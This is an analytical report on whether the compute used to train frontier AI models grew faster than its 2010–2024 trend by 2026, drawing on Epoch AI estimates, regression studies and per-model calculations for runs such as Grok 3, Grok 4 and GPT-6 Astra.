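# Whether frontier AI training compute grew faster than its earlier trend by 2026

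## What is counted, and what would show a change of trend

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers usually count only the final training run, leaving out experiments and failed attempts. The compute used in the largest runs grew about four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centers. The question is whether growth has been faster since, and whether any change came from the US government's turn toward promoting AI in 2025 or from demand for reasoning models. These models, which first came out in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer.

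On the evidence available in December 2026, the largest known training runs are on or somewhat below the old trend, while the largest data centers have grown faster than the leading systems did before 2025. Rising revenue and investment explain that construction more readily than federal policy does, and the available figures are not enough to isolate a separate effect of the policy.

The policy shift moved away from federal safety rules for AI and toward speeding up AI development and the construction it needs. Its effect on compute is open to dispute for two reasons. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so projects that opened in 2025 and 2026 may well have begun without the shift. AI companies' revenue was also climbing steeply over the same months.

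### Two ways to calculate training compute

Companies often do not publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders work it out. One way is to count the operations that the model's design requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the factor of 6. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass needs two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass, so it adds another 4 FLOP per parameter.

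GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.1 × 10²³.

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, belong in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 235 billion parameters would overstate the training compute more than tenfold.

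The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 percent. Its worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI image model whose training took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. A V100 can do at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at 30 percent utilisation the total is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

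Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the inputs are available, because this doesn't require guessing utilisation. For the leading closed models, the inputs mostly aren't available. When even the hardware is unknown, its researchers sometimes infer compute from benchmark scores by comparing a model with others whose compute they know. This is a risky way to judge a trend, because a company that found a better training method would appear to have used more compute.

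Epoch AI's training compute estimates have 90 percent intervals of a factor of 3 either way if graded "Confident", 10 if "Likely" and about 31 if "Speculative". The GPT-4 estimate is graded "Speculative" because the figures for its hardware and training time come from secondhand reports. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly on Anthropic's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gave a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

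An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit could therefore nearly double the FLOP count of a run on the same chips in the same time. The switch would raise the trend line once, but would not make it steeper afterward.

### Runs, sites, companies and the world

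Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while the capacity of data centers and chip stocks is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The hardware formula converts between them. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, would perform roughly 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. Epoch AI gives the same figure for Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. But a site's size sets only an upper limit on the compute a run there could use. The owner may spend much of the capacity on inference (running finished models for users), one site may hold several clusters of linked chips, and one cluster may span several sites.

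To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Most of these estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way, which is much less than the uncertainty in estimates for individual training runs.

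The unit is based on specifications, though, and real performance can change at a different rate. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

Worldwide installed capacity is the total capacity of all AI chips in existence or in use, while additions are the capacity of the chips sold in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, three times the total a year earlier, so about 13 million of those were sold in 2025. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as large as in 2025, the total would grow 2.7-fold, only a little less than the threefold growth of the year before. A slowdown or surge therefore shows up first in additions, and later and less clearly in installed capacity. Chips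 also take time to install after they are sold. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

One company's capacity is the compute it can use, whether it owns the chips or rents them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled each year. If two companies together started with a fifth of the world's compute and both sets of growth rates continued, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, they could not keep growing fourfold a year unless the world's stock grew faster. A single site's compute can also grow faster than the world's stock as long as owners put a rising share of their chips in one place.

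Training compute has grown faster than the performance of leading AI supercomputers, partly because training runs have become longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, and the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's summary. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times. On a log scale, a third of a 4.5x annual trend is about 1.65x a year. At that rate, a three-month run becomes a year-long run in less than three years, and few developers would want to wait that long for a model. Once runs stop getting longer, developers must either use more chips, perhaps across several sites, or accept slower growth.

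### Growth factors and straight lines

A growth factor is the multiple by which a quantity grows in a year. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is C = C₀ × gᵗ. Taking logarithms gives log C = log C₀ + t × log g, a straight line with slope log g. Charts of training compute therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount. A growth factor of 5x is a slope of 0.7 powers of ten a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At 4x, compute doubles every six months.

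On such a chart, a trend break is a lasting change in the line's slope. A single very large model is only a point above the line, but it is easy to mistake for a trend break when it has just been released. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, was trained with 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and no model in Epoch AI's list exceeded that for fourteen months. Grok 3 then used seven times as much compute. At the trend rate of 4.5x a year, the record would have risen sixfold over the same period, so Grok 3 brought it almost exactly back to the trend line, even though the increase looked like a leap.

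### How large a change would be visible

Suppose growth had risen from 4.5x to 6x a year at the start of 2025. Two years later the largest run would be (6 ÷ 4.5)², or 1.8, times as large as on the old trend. The same arithmetic for other rates gives:

| Growth factor from the start of 2025 | Doubling time | Size relative to the 4.5x trend after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
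| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 4.5x (no change) | 5.5 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 9x | 3.8 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A 1.8-fold gap is within the error of even a "Confident" estimate. With growth of 6x a year, the gap would take almost four years to reach threefold and eight years to reach tenfold. If growth rose to 9x a year, the largest run after two years would be four times bigger than under the earlier trend. A few well-documented models should be enough to show that difference, but a single "Likely" estimate would not.

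Averaging over many models reduces random errors but not errors that the estimates share. The most serious shared error comes from developers not disclosing their training compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI acknowledged having limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. If the largest runs go unreported, the estimated growth rate will fall even if actual growth has not slowed.

Past regressions give a sense of how blunt the instrument is. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x a year with a 90 percent interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. More than two years of data could not tell a near-stall from an explosion. (Notable models include many small ones, so they scatter more than the largest do.)

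Longer series give narrower intervals but hide recent changes. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x. If growth had been 4.5x a year for five years and then 9x a year for two, the average over the seven years would be about 5.5x, inside that interval even though the growth factor had doubled.

An acceleration would be easier to detect in chip capacity than in training runs, and could show up there much sooner. If capacity growth rose from 2.5x to 3.5x a year, capacity after two years would be almost twice what it would have been at the old rate. That difference is larger than the usual error in estimates of chip sales, which is a factor of 1.5.

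A claimed trend break has to pass three tests, and claims most often fail the one that requires the same quantity on both sides of the comparison. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed New York Times figures for OpenAI's models, from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Those figures give growth of about 9x a year, twice the usual trend, because they start from a model that was tiny for its time. ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition model released a month before GPT-1, had used almost 500 times as much compute. Measured from GPT-3, which was the largest model of its day, the same series grows a little under 4x a year. Chip figures can mislead in a similar way. Epoch AI found that the installed capacity of Nvidia chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019, and Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found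 3.3x a year since 2022 for all the major chip designers. The two rates cover different chips and different years, so the difference between them does not prove that growth sped up.

The gap must also be larger than the measurement error, for the reasons shown in the table, and it must persist over several models or several quarters. In October 2026, Epoch AI applied both standards to chip sales. It found signs that growth in additions had slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and might have been only a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

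Even when a change of trend is established, it is hard to date. Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018, but Epoch AI, using data up to May 2024, could only date the slowdown to between October 2016 and August 2019. The first reasoning models appeared only months before the 2025 policy shift. Training compute data cannot separate two possible causes that close together, so evidence for either has to come from other records, such as when companies ordered chips and started construction.

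## Regressions on published models: the trend up to 2024

The figure of four- to fivefold growth a year comes from a study Epoch AI published in May 2024. Its researchers plotted the training compute of published models against release date on a logarithmic scale and fitted lines to the points. The growth rate depends a good deal on which models are included in the fit.

### Which models count

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) started the database with 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. By May 2024 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 two years earlier. A model was notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognised benchmark, it mattered historically, or a widely used product relied on it. Staff find candidates in literature reviews, company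 releases and news coverage, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. They usually add prominent models within days, but minor ones can take months.

Many notable models are small academic projects, so to follow the largest runs, the study uses frontier models, which it defines as those that ranked in the top 10 by training compute among all models released up to that date. A model that qualifies stays in the sample even after larger ones overtake it. The compute needed to qualify rises quickly. By estimates Epoch AI has since published, Meta's Llama 3-70B ranked eleventh when it came out in April 2024 and would narrowly miss the sample, although it used three times as much compute as Google's PaLM, which held the record two years earlier.

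Estimated growth depends heavily on this definition. Sevilla and colleagues had instead selected models whose compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time, on a log scale. When Epoch AI applied that older rule to the 2024 data, growth since 2010 was 3.7x a year, against 5.3x for the running top 10. The size of the top group matters little, since any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives between 5.15x and 5.44x.

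### Four curves

The researchers fitted four kinds of curve to each group of models. A simple exponential is a straight line on the log scale. A kinked exponential changes slope at some date t*:

log C = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t*)

Here C is training compute and t is time. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so a negative c means a slowdown. A discontinuous exponential can also jump up or down at the break. In a hyperbolic curve, the growth factor keeps rising, so there is no single break.

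A curve with more adjustable numbers always fits past data at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The study uses the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, n the number of models and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. Lower is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence. The researchers chose the break date that gave the lowest BIC, as long as at least ten models lay on each side. They also fitted each curve to nine-tenths of the data and measured its errors on the remaining tenth. To get intervals, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the models and repeated the fits.

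The differences in BIC from the simple exponential were as follows. A negative number favours the more complicated curve.

| Curve | Notable models | Frontier models | Frontier without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Top 10 language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked | +6.2 | −37.9 | −20.9 | −14.9 |
| Discontinuous | +9.5 | −44.2 | −19.2 | −15.5 |
| Hyperbolic | +2.7 | +36.7 | +39.1 | +18.7 |

For frontier models a break is therefore much better supported than a straight line, and the break is a slowdown. The growth factors that Epoch AI drew from these fits are:

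| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier, after the slowdown | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models, after their slowdown | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

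The study labels some of its intervals as 90 percent in one place and 80 percent in another, so the true 90 percent ranges may be a little wider than those reported.

The growth rate for language models was as high as 9.5x because these models started far behind the frontier. In 2017 the largest training runs were mostly in other fields, such as image recognition and games. Language models caught up by about the time of GPT-3, and from then on their compute could grow only as fast as the frontier itself. The estimate for growth after mid-2020 is uncertain. It is 5.0x if the fitted curve can only change slope and 6.7x if it can also jump, and the two versions have nearly the same BIC.

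Estimates for single companies are even less certain. The study found that training compute for OpenAI's top models grew 5.3x a year (interval 2.5x to 10.2x), or 10.9x a year when only the five flagship GPT models are included (interval 4.0x to 62.6x). The researchers also checked whether Google's growth accelerated with Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Growth appeared to have sped up or slowed down depending on the details of the statistical model, so they kept the straight-line fit.

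### Why an acceleration among notable models remained possible

For notable models, the straight line scored best, but only narrowly. The best-fitting kinked curve breaks in December 2018, with faster growth afterward, and it scored better than the straight line in 42 percent of the resamples. A chi-squared test, which penalises complexity less than the BIC does at this sample size, favoured the kink (p of about 0.01). In cross-validation, the hyperbolic curve did slightly better than the other three.

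The models are too scattered to settle the question. Judging by the cross-validation errors, a typical notable model lay a factor of about 60 above or below the fitted line, compared with about 5 for frontier models. Across the resamples, the break falls anywhere from November 2013 to October 2023, and the growth factor after it ranges from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. The upper end is absurdly high because some resamples place the break so late that barely ten models are left to estimate the slope.

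Epoch AI's later fit to 428 notable models released up to September 2025 was steeper, at 4.7x a year with an interval from 4.3x to 5.2x (the headline figure on the same page is 4.4x). This is weak evidence of acceleration, because the interval overlaps the earlier one and the rules for including models have changed. Epoch AI's documentation now requires 5,000 citations instead of 1,000 and admits models for being expensive to train. Both changes could tilt the sample toward large recent models and steepen the fitted trend even if actual growth had stayed the same.

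### The 2018 slowdown and the AlphaGo models

Three earlier analyses had disagreed about the same years, largely because of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that play the board game Go, which DeepMind released in 2017. Both used reinforcement learning, and most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data.

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that training compute had grown roughly tenfold a year since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The analysis rested on 15 systems, of which the Go programs used the most compute. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov estimated that the compute used in the largest run had less than doubled since then, and that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

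AlphaGo Zero, an outlier, strongly affected both results. It made growth look faster when it was the newest point on the chart, because it pulled up the end of the trend line, and then made growth look as though it had nearly stopped when it became the starting point for the next few years. Lyzhov was right that the tenfold pace was over. Staying on it would have taken about 100 times GPT-3's compute by early 2021, and no model reached that until Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. But the near-standstill did not last, and record training compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

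Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile the two claims by assigning large-scale models to a separate trend that began around 2015. They estimated that training compute doubled every 10 months for these models and every 6 months for ordinary ones. They had fewer than 20 large-scale models and warned that the slower rate might be noise. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, then limited the analysis to models with at least a tenth of the previous record's compute and again found that a kinked line fitted much better than a straight one. Lohn suggested diminishing returns as the likely cause and doubted that anyone could return to the pace of the 2010s.

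In the 2024 study, Epoch AI ran the frontier fits with and without the two Go programs. The fits still show a slowdown without them, but the evidence for it is weaker. With them, the kinked curve gives growth of 3.3x a year after 2018 and dates the break to within about 13 months. Excluding them raises the growth rate to 4.2x and widens the range of possible dates to almost three years, so the apparent precision came from two data points. Compounded from GPT-3's release to September 2026, the gap between 3.3x and 4.2x makes a fourfold difference in the projected size of the largest run.

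The figures for the Go programs have since changed as well. Lyzhov put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times lower. AlphaGo Zero was not an outlier at the lower figure, because Google's translation system GNMT had used ten times as much compute a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which runs to July 2025, contains no explanation for the revision, so it is hard to say which number is right. Whichever is right, the discrepancy is a good reason to distrust any trend break that depends on one or two models, particularly when they are the newest or use their compute in an unusual way.

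It is not known why growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI finds it plausible that early deep learning used far less compute than was available, so researchers could scale up quickly on small clusters until runs reached about 10²² FLOP, after which they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch AI says it is not confident in this explanation.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

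In the hardware formula, the growth factors of chip numbers, speed, utilisation and time multiply. Epoch AI estimated them for frontier models released since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | about 27% |

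Each share is the logarithm of one growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For example, ln 1.69 is about 0.52, which is 40 percent of the sum, 1.29. Over six years, these rates multiply the number of chips by 23, the length of runs by 13 and the speed of chips by 8.

Multiplying the three factors gives growth of 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x Epoch AI measured directly. The main reason is missing data, since one model may have a known chip count but no training time, and another the reverse. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, and the researchers left it out.

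These proportions are fairly stable. Counting only the top 5 models raises the share of growth that comes from using more chips to 48 percent, and starting in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6x a year. In every version, the number of chips contributes more to growth than their speed.

### The limit on run length

Longer runs cannot keep contributing a third of the growth. In a separate analysis of 38 language models that ranked in the top 5 at release, Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that the trend would reach this limit around May 2027.

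The reason is that a long run has to start early, with older chips and older methods. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date and trains it for T years. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, or about 4.05x together. A run that starts T years before release therefore gets less out of each month by a factor of 4.05ᵀ, and its total useful work is proportional to

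T × 4.05⁻ᵀ

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months, the same as the study's median estimate.

The inputs are uncertain, so the limit could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months, and runs could reach it any time from August 2025 to September 2029. Under the formula, a six-month run achieves about 94 percent as much as one of ideal length, so a developer gives up little by stopping at six months. On the 1.4x trend, frontier runs would have reached six months in spring 2026, so run length may already have levelled off.

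If it has, and nothing else has changed, training compute would grow about 2.4x a year from more and faster chips alone, close to the 2.5x a year at which the leading AI supercomputers grew up to 2025. To keep training compute growing 4.2x a year, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run about 3x a year instead of 1.7x. Clusters could then grow much faster than before without training compute growing faster than its earlier trend.

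### What the old trend predicts for 2025 and 2026

The 2024 study tested its growth rate by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and came out in late May 2020. Growth of 4x to 5x a year would give 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released that month, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is a close match, but the researchers chose the rate after seeing the outcome. They also calculated growth rates using only data up to June 2020, and found 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. A forecaster who took those rates as the plausible range would have predicted between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for December 2023. The true value lies within that range, but the range spans a factor of 15.

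Extending the 4x to 5x range gives a yardstick for later runs. From GPT-3's release to 1 July 2025 is 5.09 years, and to 1 September 2026 it is 6.26 years:

- July 2025, at 4x: 3 × 10²³ × 4⁵·⁰⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- July 2025, at 5x: 3 × 10²³ × 5⁵·⁰⁹ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP
- September 2026, at 4x: 3 × 10²³ × 4⁶·²⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP
- September 2026, at 5x: 3 × 10²³ × 5⁶·²⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Starting from a later model moves the band:

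| Starting model | Training compute | July 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3.0 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 7.2 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ to 5.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ to 4.1 × 10²⁷ |

Later starting points give narrower bands only because 4x and 5x growth have had less time to diverge. Any error in the starting estimate changes the band by the same proportion, so if GPT-4 used half as much compute as estimated, its band falls by half. GPT-3 is the safest starting point because OpenAI published the parameter and token counts behind its estimate.

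The band also leaves out the uncertainty in the growth rate. The full interval for frontier models after 2018 is 3.6x to 4.9x a year, which puts the line extrapolated from GPT-3 between 9 × 10²⁶ and 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026. A record of 10²⁷ FLOP at that date would be well below the 4x line but still just consistent with the growth measured up to 2024.

The number of very large models is another check that depends less on a single record. Epoch AI projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Three had done so by September 2025, according to its own list, and later models can be counted only if outsiders can estimate their compute.

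### How much of 2026 is in the current estimate

Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, still puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. The fit probably includes little or no data from 2026, so it does not confirm that the trend held through that year. The dashboard gives the total increase as about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year. Counting from the start of 2020, that period ends in autumn 2025. If growth had continued at the same rate until November 2026, the increase would have been about 60,000-fold.

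Other records support this. The model-by-model table that Epoch AI published with its trend for notable models includes none from after September 2025. A summary of findings that Epoch AI posted in the second half of 2026 still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. The dashboard doesn't list the models behind its figure, so the fit may include a few from 2026. A model needed only about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to enter the top 5 on the 2025 list, a tenth of what Grok 4 used.

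## Estimates of the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026

xAI set both known records of 2025, and both fit the old trend. Grok 3 was well inside the band projected from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year, and Grok 4 was near the lower edge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was probably larger than either. OpenAI has disclosed roughly how many chips it used but not for how long, and reasonable assumptions put the run anywhere from less than half the 4x line to one and a half times that line.

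| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Main basis | Band at release (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Chips, training time, xAI's statements | 2.1 × 10²⁶ to 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | 2.2 × 10²⁶ to 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with smaller Claude models | 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 9.1 × 10²⁶ |
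| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Assumed scale-up from Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 10²⁷ | Anthropic's total compute | 1.0 × 10²⁷ to 3.7 × 10²⁷ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8 × 10²⁶ to 2.7 × 10²⁷ | Number of chips, assumed training time | 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 7.2 × 10²⁷ |

### Estimating a run that the developer has not disclosed

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* sorts Epoch AI's records by whether the developer reported the compute or Epoch AI estimated it from hardware, cost or benchmark scores. Hardware usually gives the best estimates. If a company has published the type and number of its chips, the training time and the number format, only utilisation remains uncertain, and the usual range of 30 to 50 percent keeps the error below a factor of two. Companies seldom publish all of these details. Epoch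 AI mentions developers who say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, did not report the number format, which Epoch AI says could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Training cost is a weaker guide to compute, because one statement about cost can fit very different estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which could mean $40 million or $80 million. At $4 per H100-hour, $40 million buys 10 million hours, which yields 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 per H100-hour, $80 million buys 40 million hours, which yields 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 13 times as much, at 50 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic.

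Price per token and output speed are even weaker evidence, because they help estimate only the model's size, not how many tokens the developer trained it on. The cost of running a model rises roughly in proportion to its active parameters. Developers who want the most from their compute increase parameters and training tokens together, so a model with twice the active parameters takes about four times the training compute. A company that charges twice as much for a new model may therefore have used four times the compute to train it, or it may only have raised its profit margin. Output speed limits how large the model can be, since the chips must read its parameters from memory each time they produce a token. But software that drafts several tokens at once can make a large model about three times as fast.

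Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several closed models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its researchers fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute they know. They find the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score, and take the median over all the benchmarks. To test the method, they left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true compute, and the estimate for Llama 3.1-405B was about two-thirds of its true compute.

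This method is poorly suited to newer models. Epoch AI declined to apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro because better algorithms would have made its training run look larger than it was. Epoch also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, since some of their performance comes from the computing they do while answering. This exclusion covers most of the leading models released since.

### Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

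Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and its estimate is the best supported of those in the table. Epoch AI based its estimates on xAI's hardware, the training time, and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. It has published two figures, 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and, in a list from mid-2025, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As a rough check, xAI's claim that Grok 3 used ten times as much compute as Grok 2 would imply 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, given an estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁵ for Grok 2. All three figures for Grok 3 are inside the band.

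The training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released ten days after Grok 3, is less certain. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its benchmark scores, which is less than a third of the 4x line, and labelled the estimate low-precision. The true figure may well be higher, because this method underestimates the compute of a model that scores poorly for its size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. If the estimate is too low by a factor of five, the top of the method's error range, GPT-4.5 used 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and falls within the band.

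OpenAI's later statements about Astra also imply a rough ceiling on GPT-4.5's training compute. If Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, GPT-4.5 used at most 100,000. Running that many H100s for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation would provide about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 8-bit. GPT-4.5's training run could therefore have been as large as Grok 3's or a fifth of its size.

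Some estimates rest on little evidence, such as Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may have used 1 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It assumed that Sonnet 4 was a scaled-up version and inferred that Opus 4, the larger model in the same family, used more compute than Sonnet 4. This gave a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4, which Epoch AI labelled speculative. Opus 4 probably didn't set a record for training compute, so the trend in the largest runs doesn't depend on this estimate.

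The Grok 4 estimate matters more, because Grok 4 is the largest known run by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for about 102 days. The researchers started from what they knew about Grok 3 and assumed how far xAI had scaled up, based on public statements they call "often vague". They also estimate that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, but they calculated both figures from the same chip-hours, so neither is an independent check.

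The chip-hours can still be compared with the FLOP figure:

246 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is lower than the published 5 × 10²⁶. To reach the published figure, xAI would have needed about 56 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, which is above the usual range, or 28 percent in 8-bit. At 3.5 × 10²⁶, Grok 4 would be exactly on the 4x line and no larger than the lower estimate for Grok 3. This is plausible because xAI's launch slides showed equal pre-training for the two models, which would mean any increase came from reinforcement learning.

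Some people believed that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025. Transformer calls the claim dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's chip-hours don't support it either, because they yield only 8.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP even at 50 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic.

### The decline in disclosure

Compute data is also incomplete for models from before 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had a compute figure.

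By mid-2025, training compute estimates had the most serious gaps for the companies that matter most to the trend. Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Only nine had high-precision estimates, and none of those came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight models, all made by OpenAI or Google, had no figure at all, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI could not tell whether another 22 models were above the threshold.

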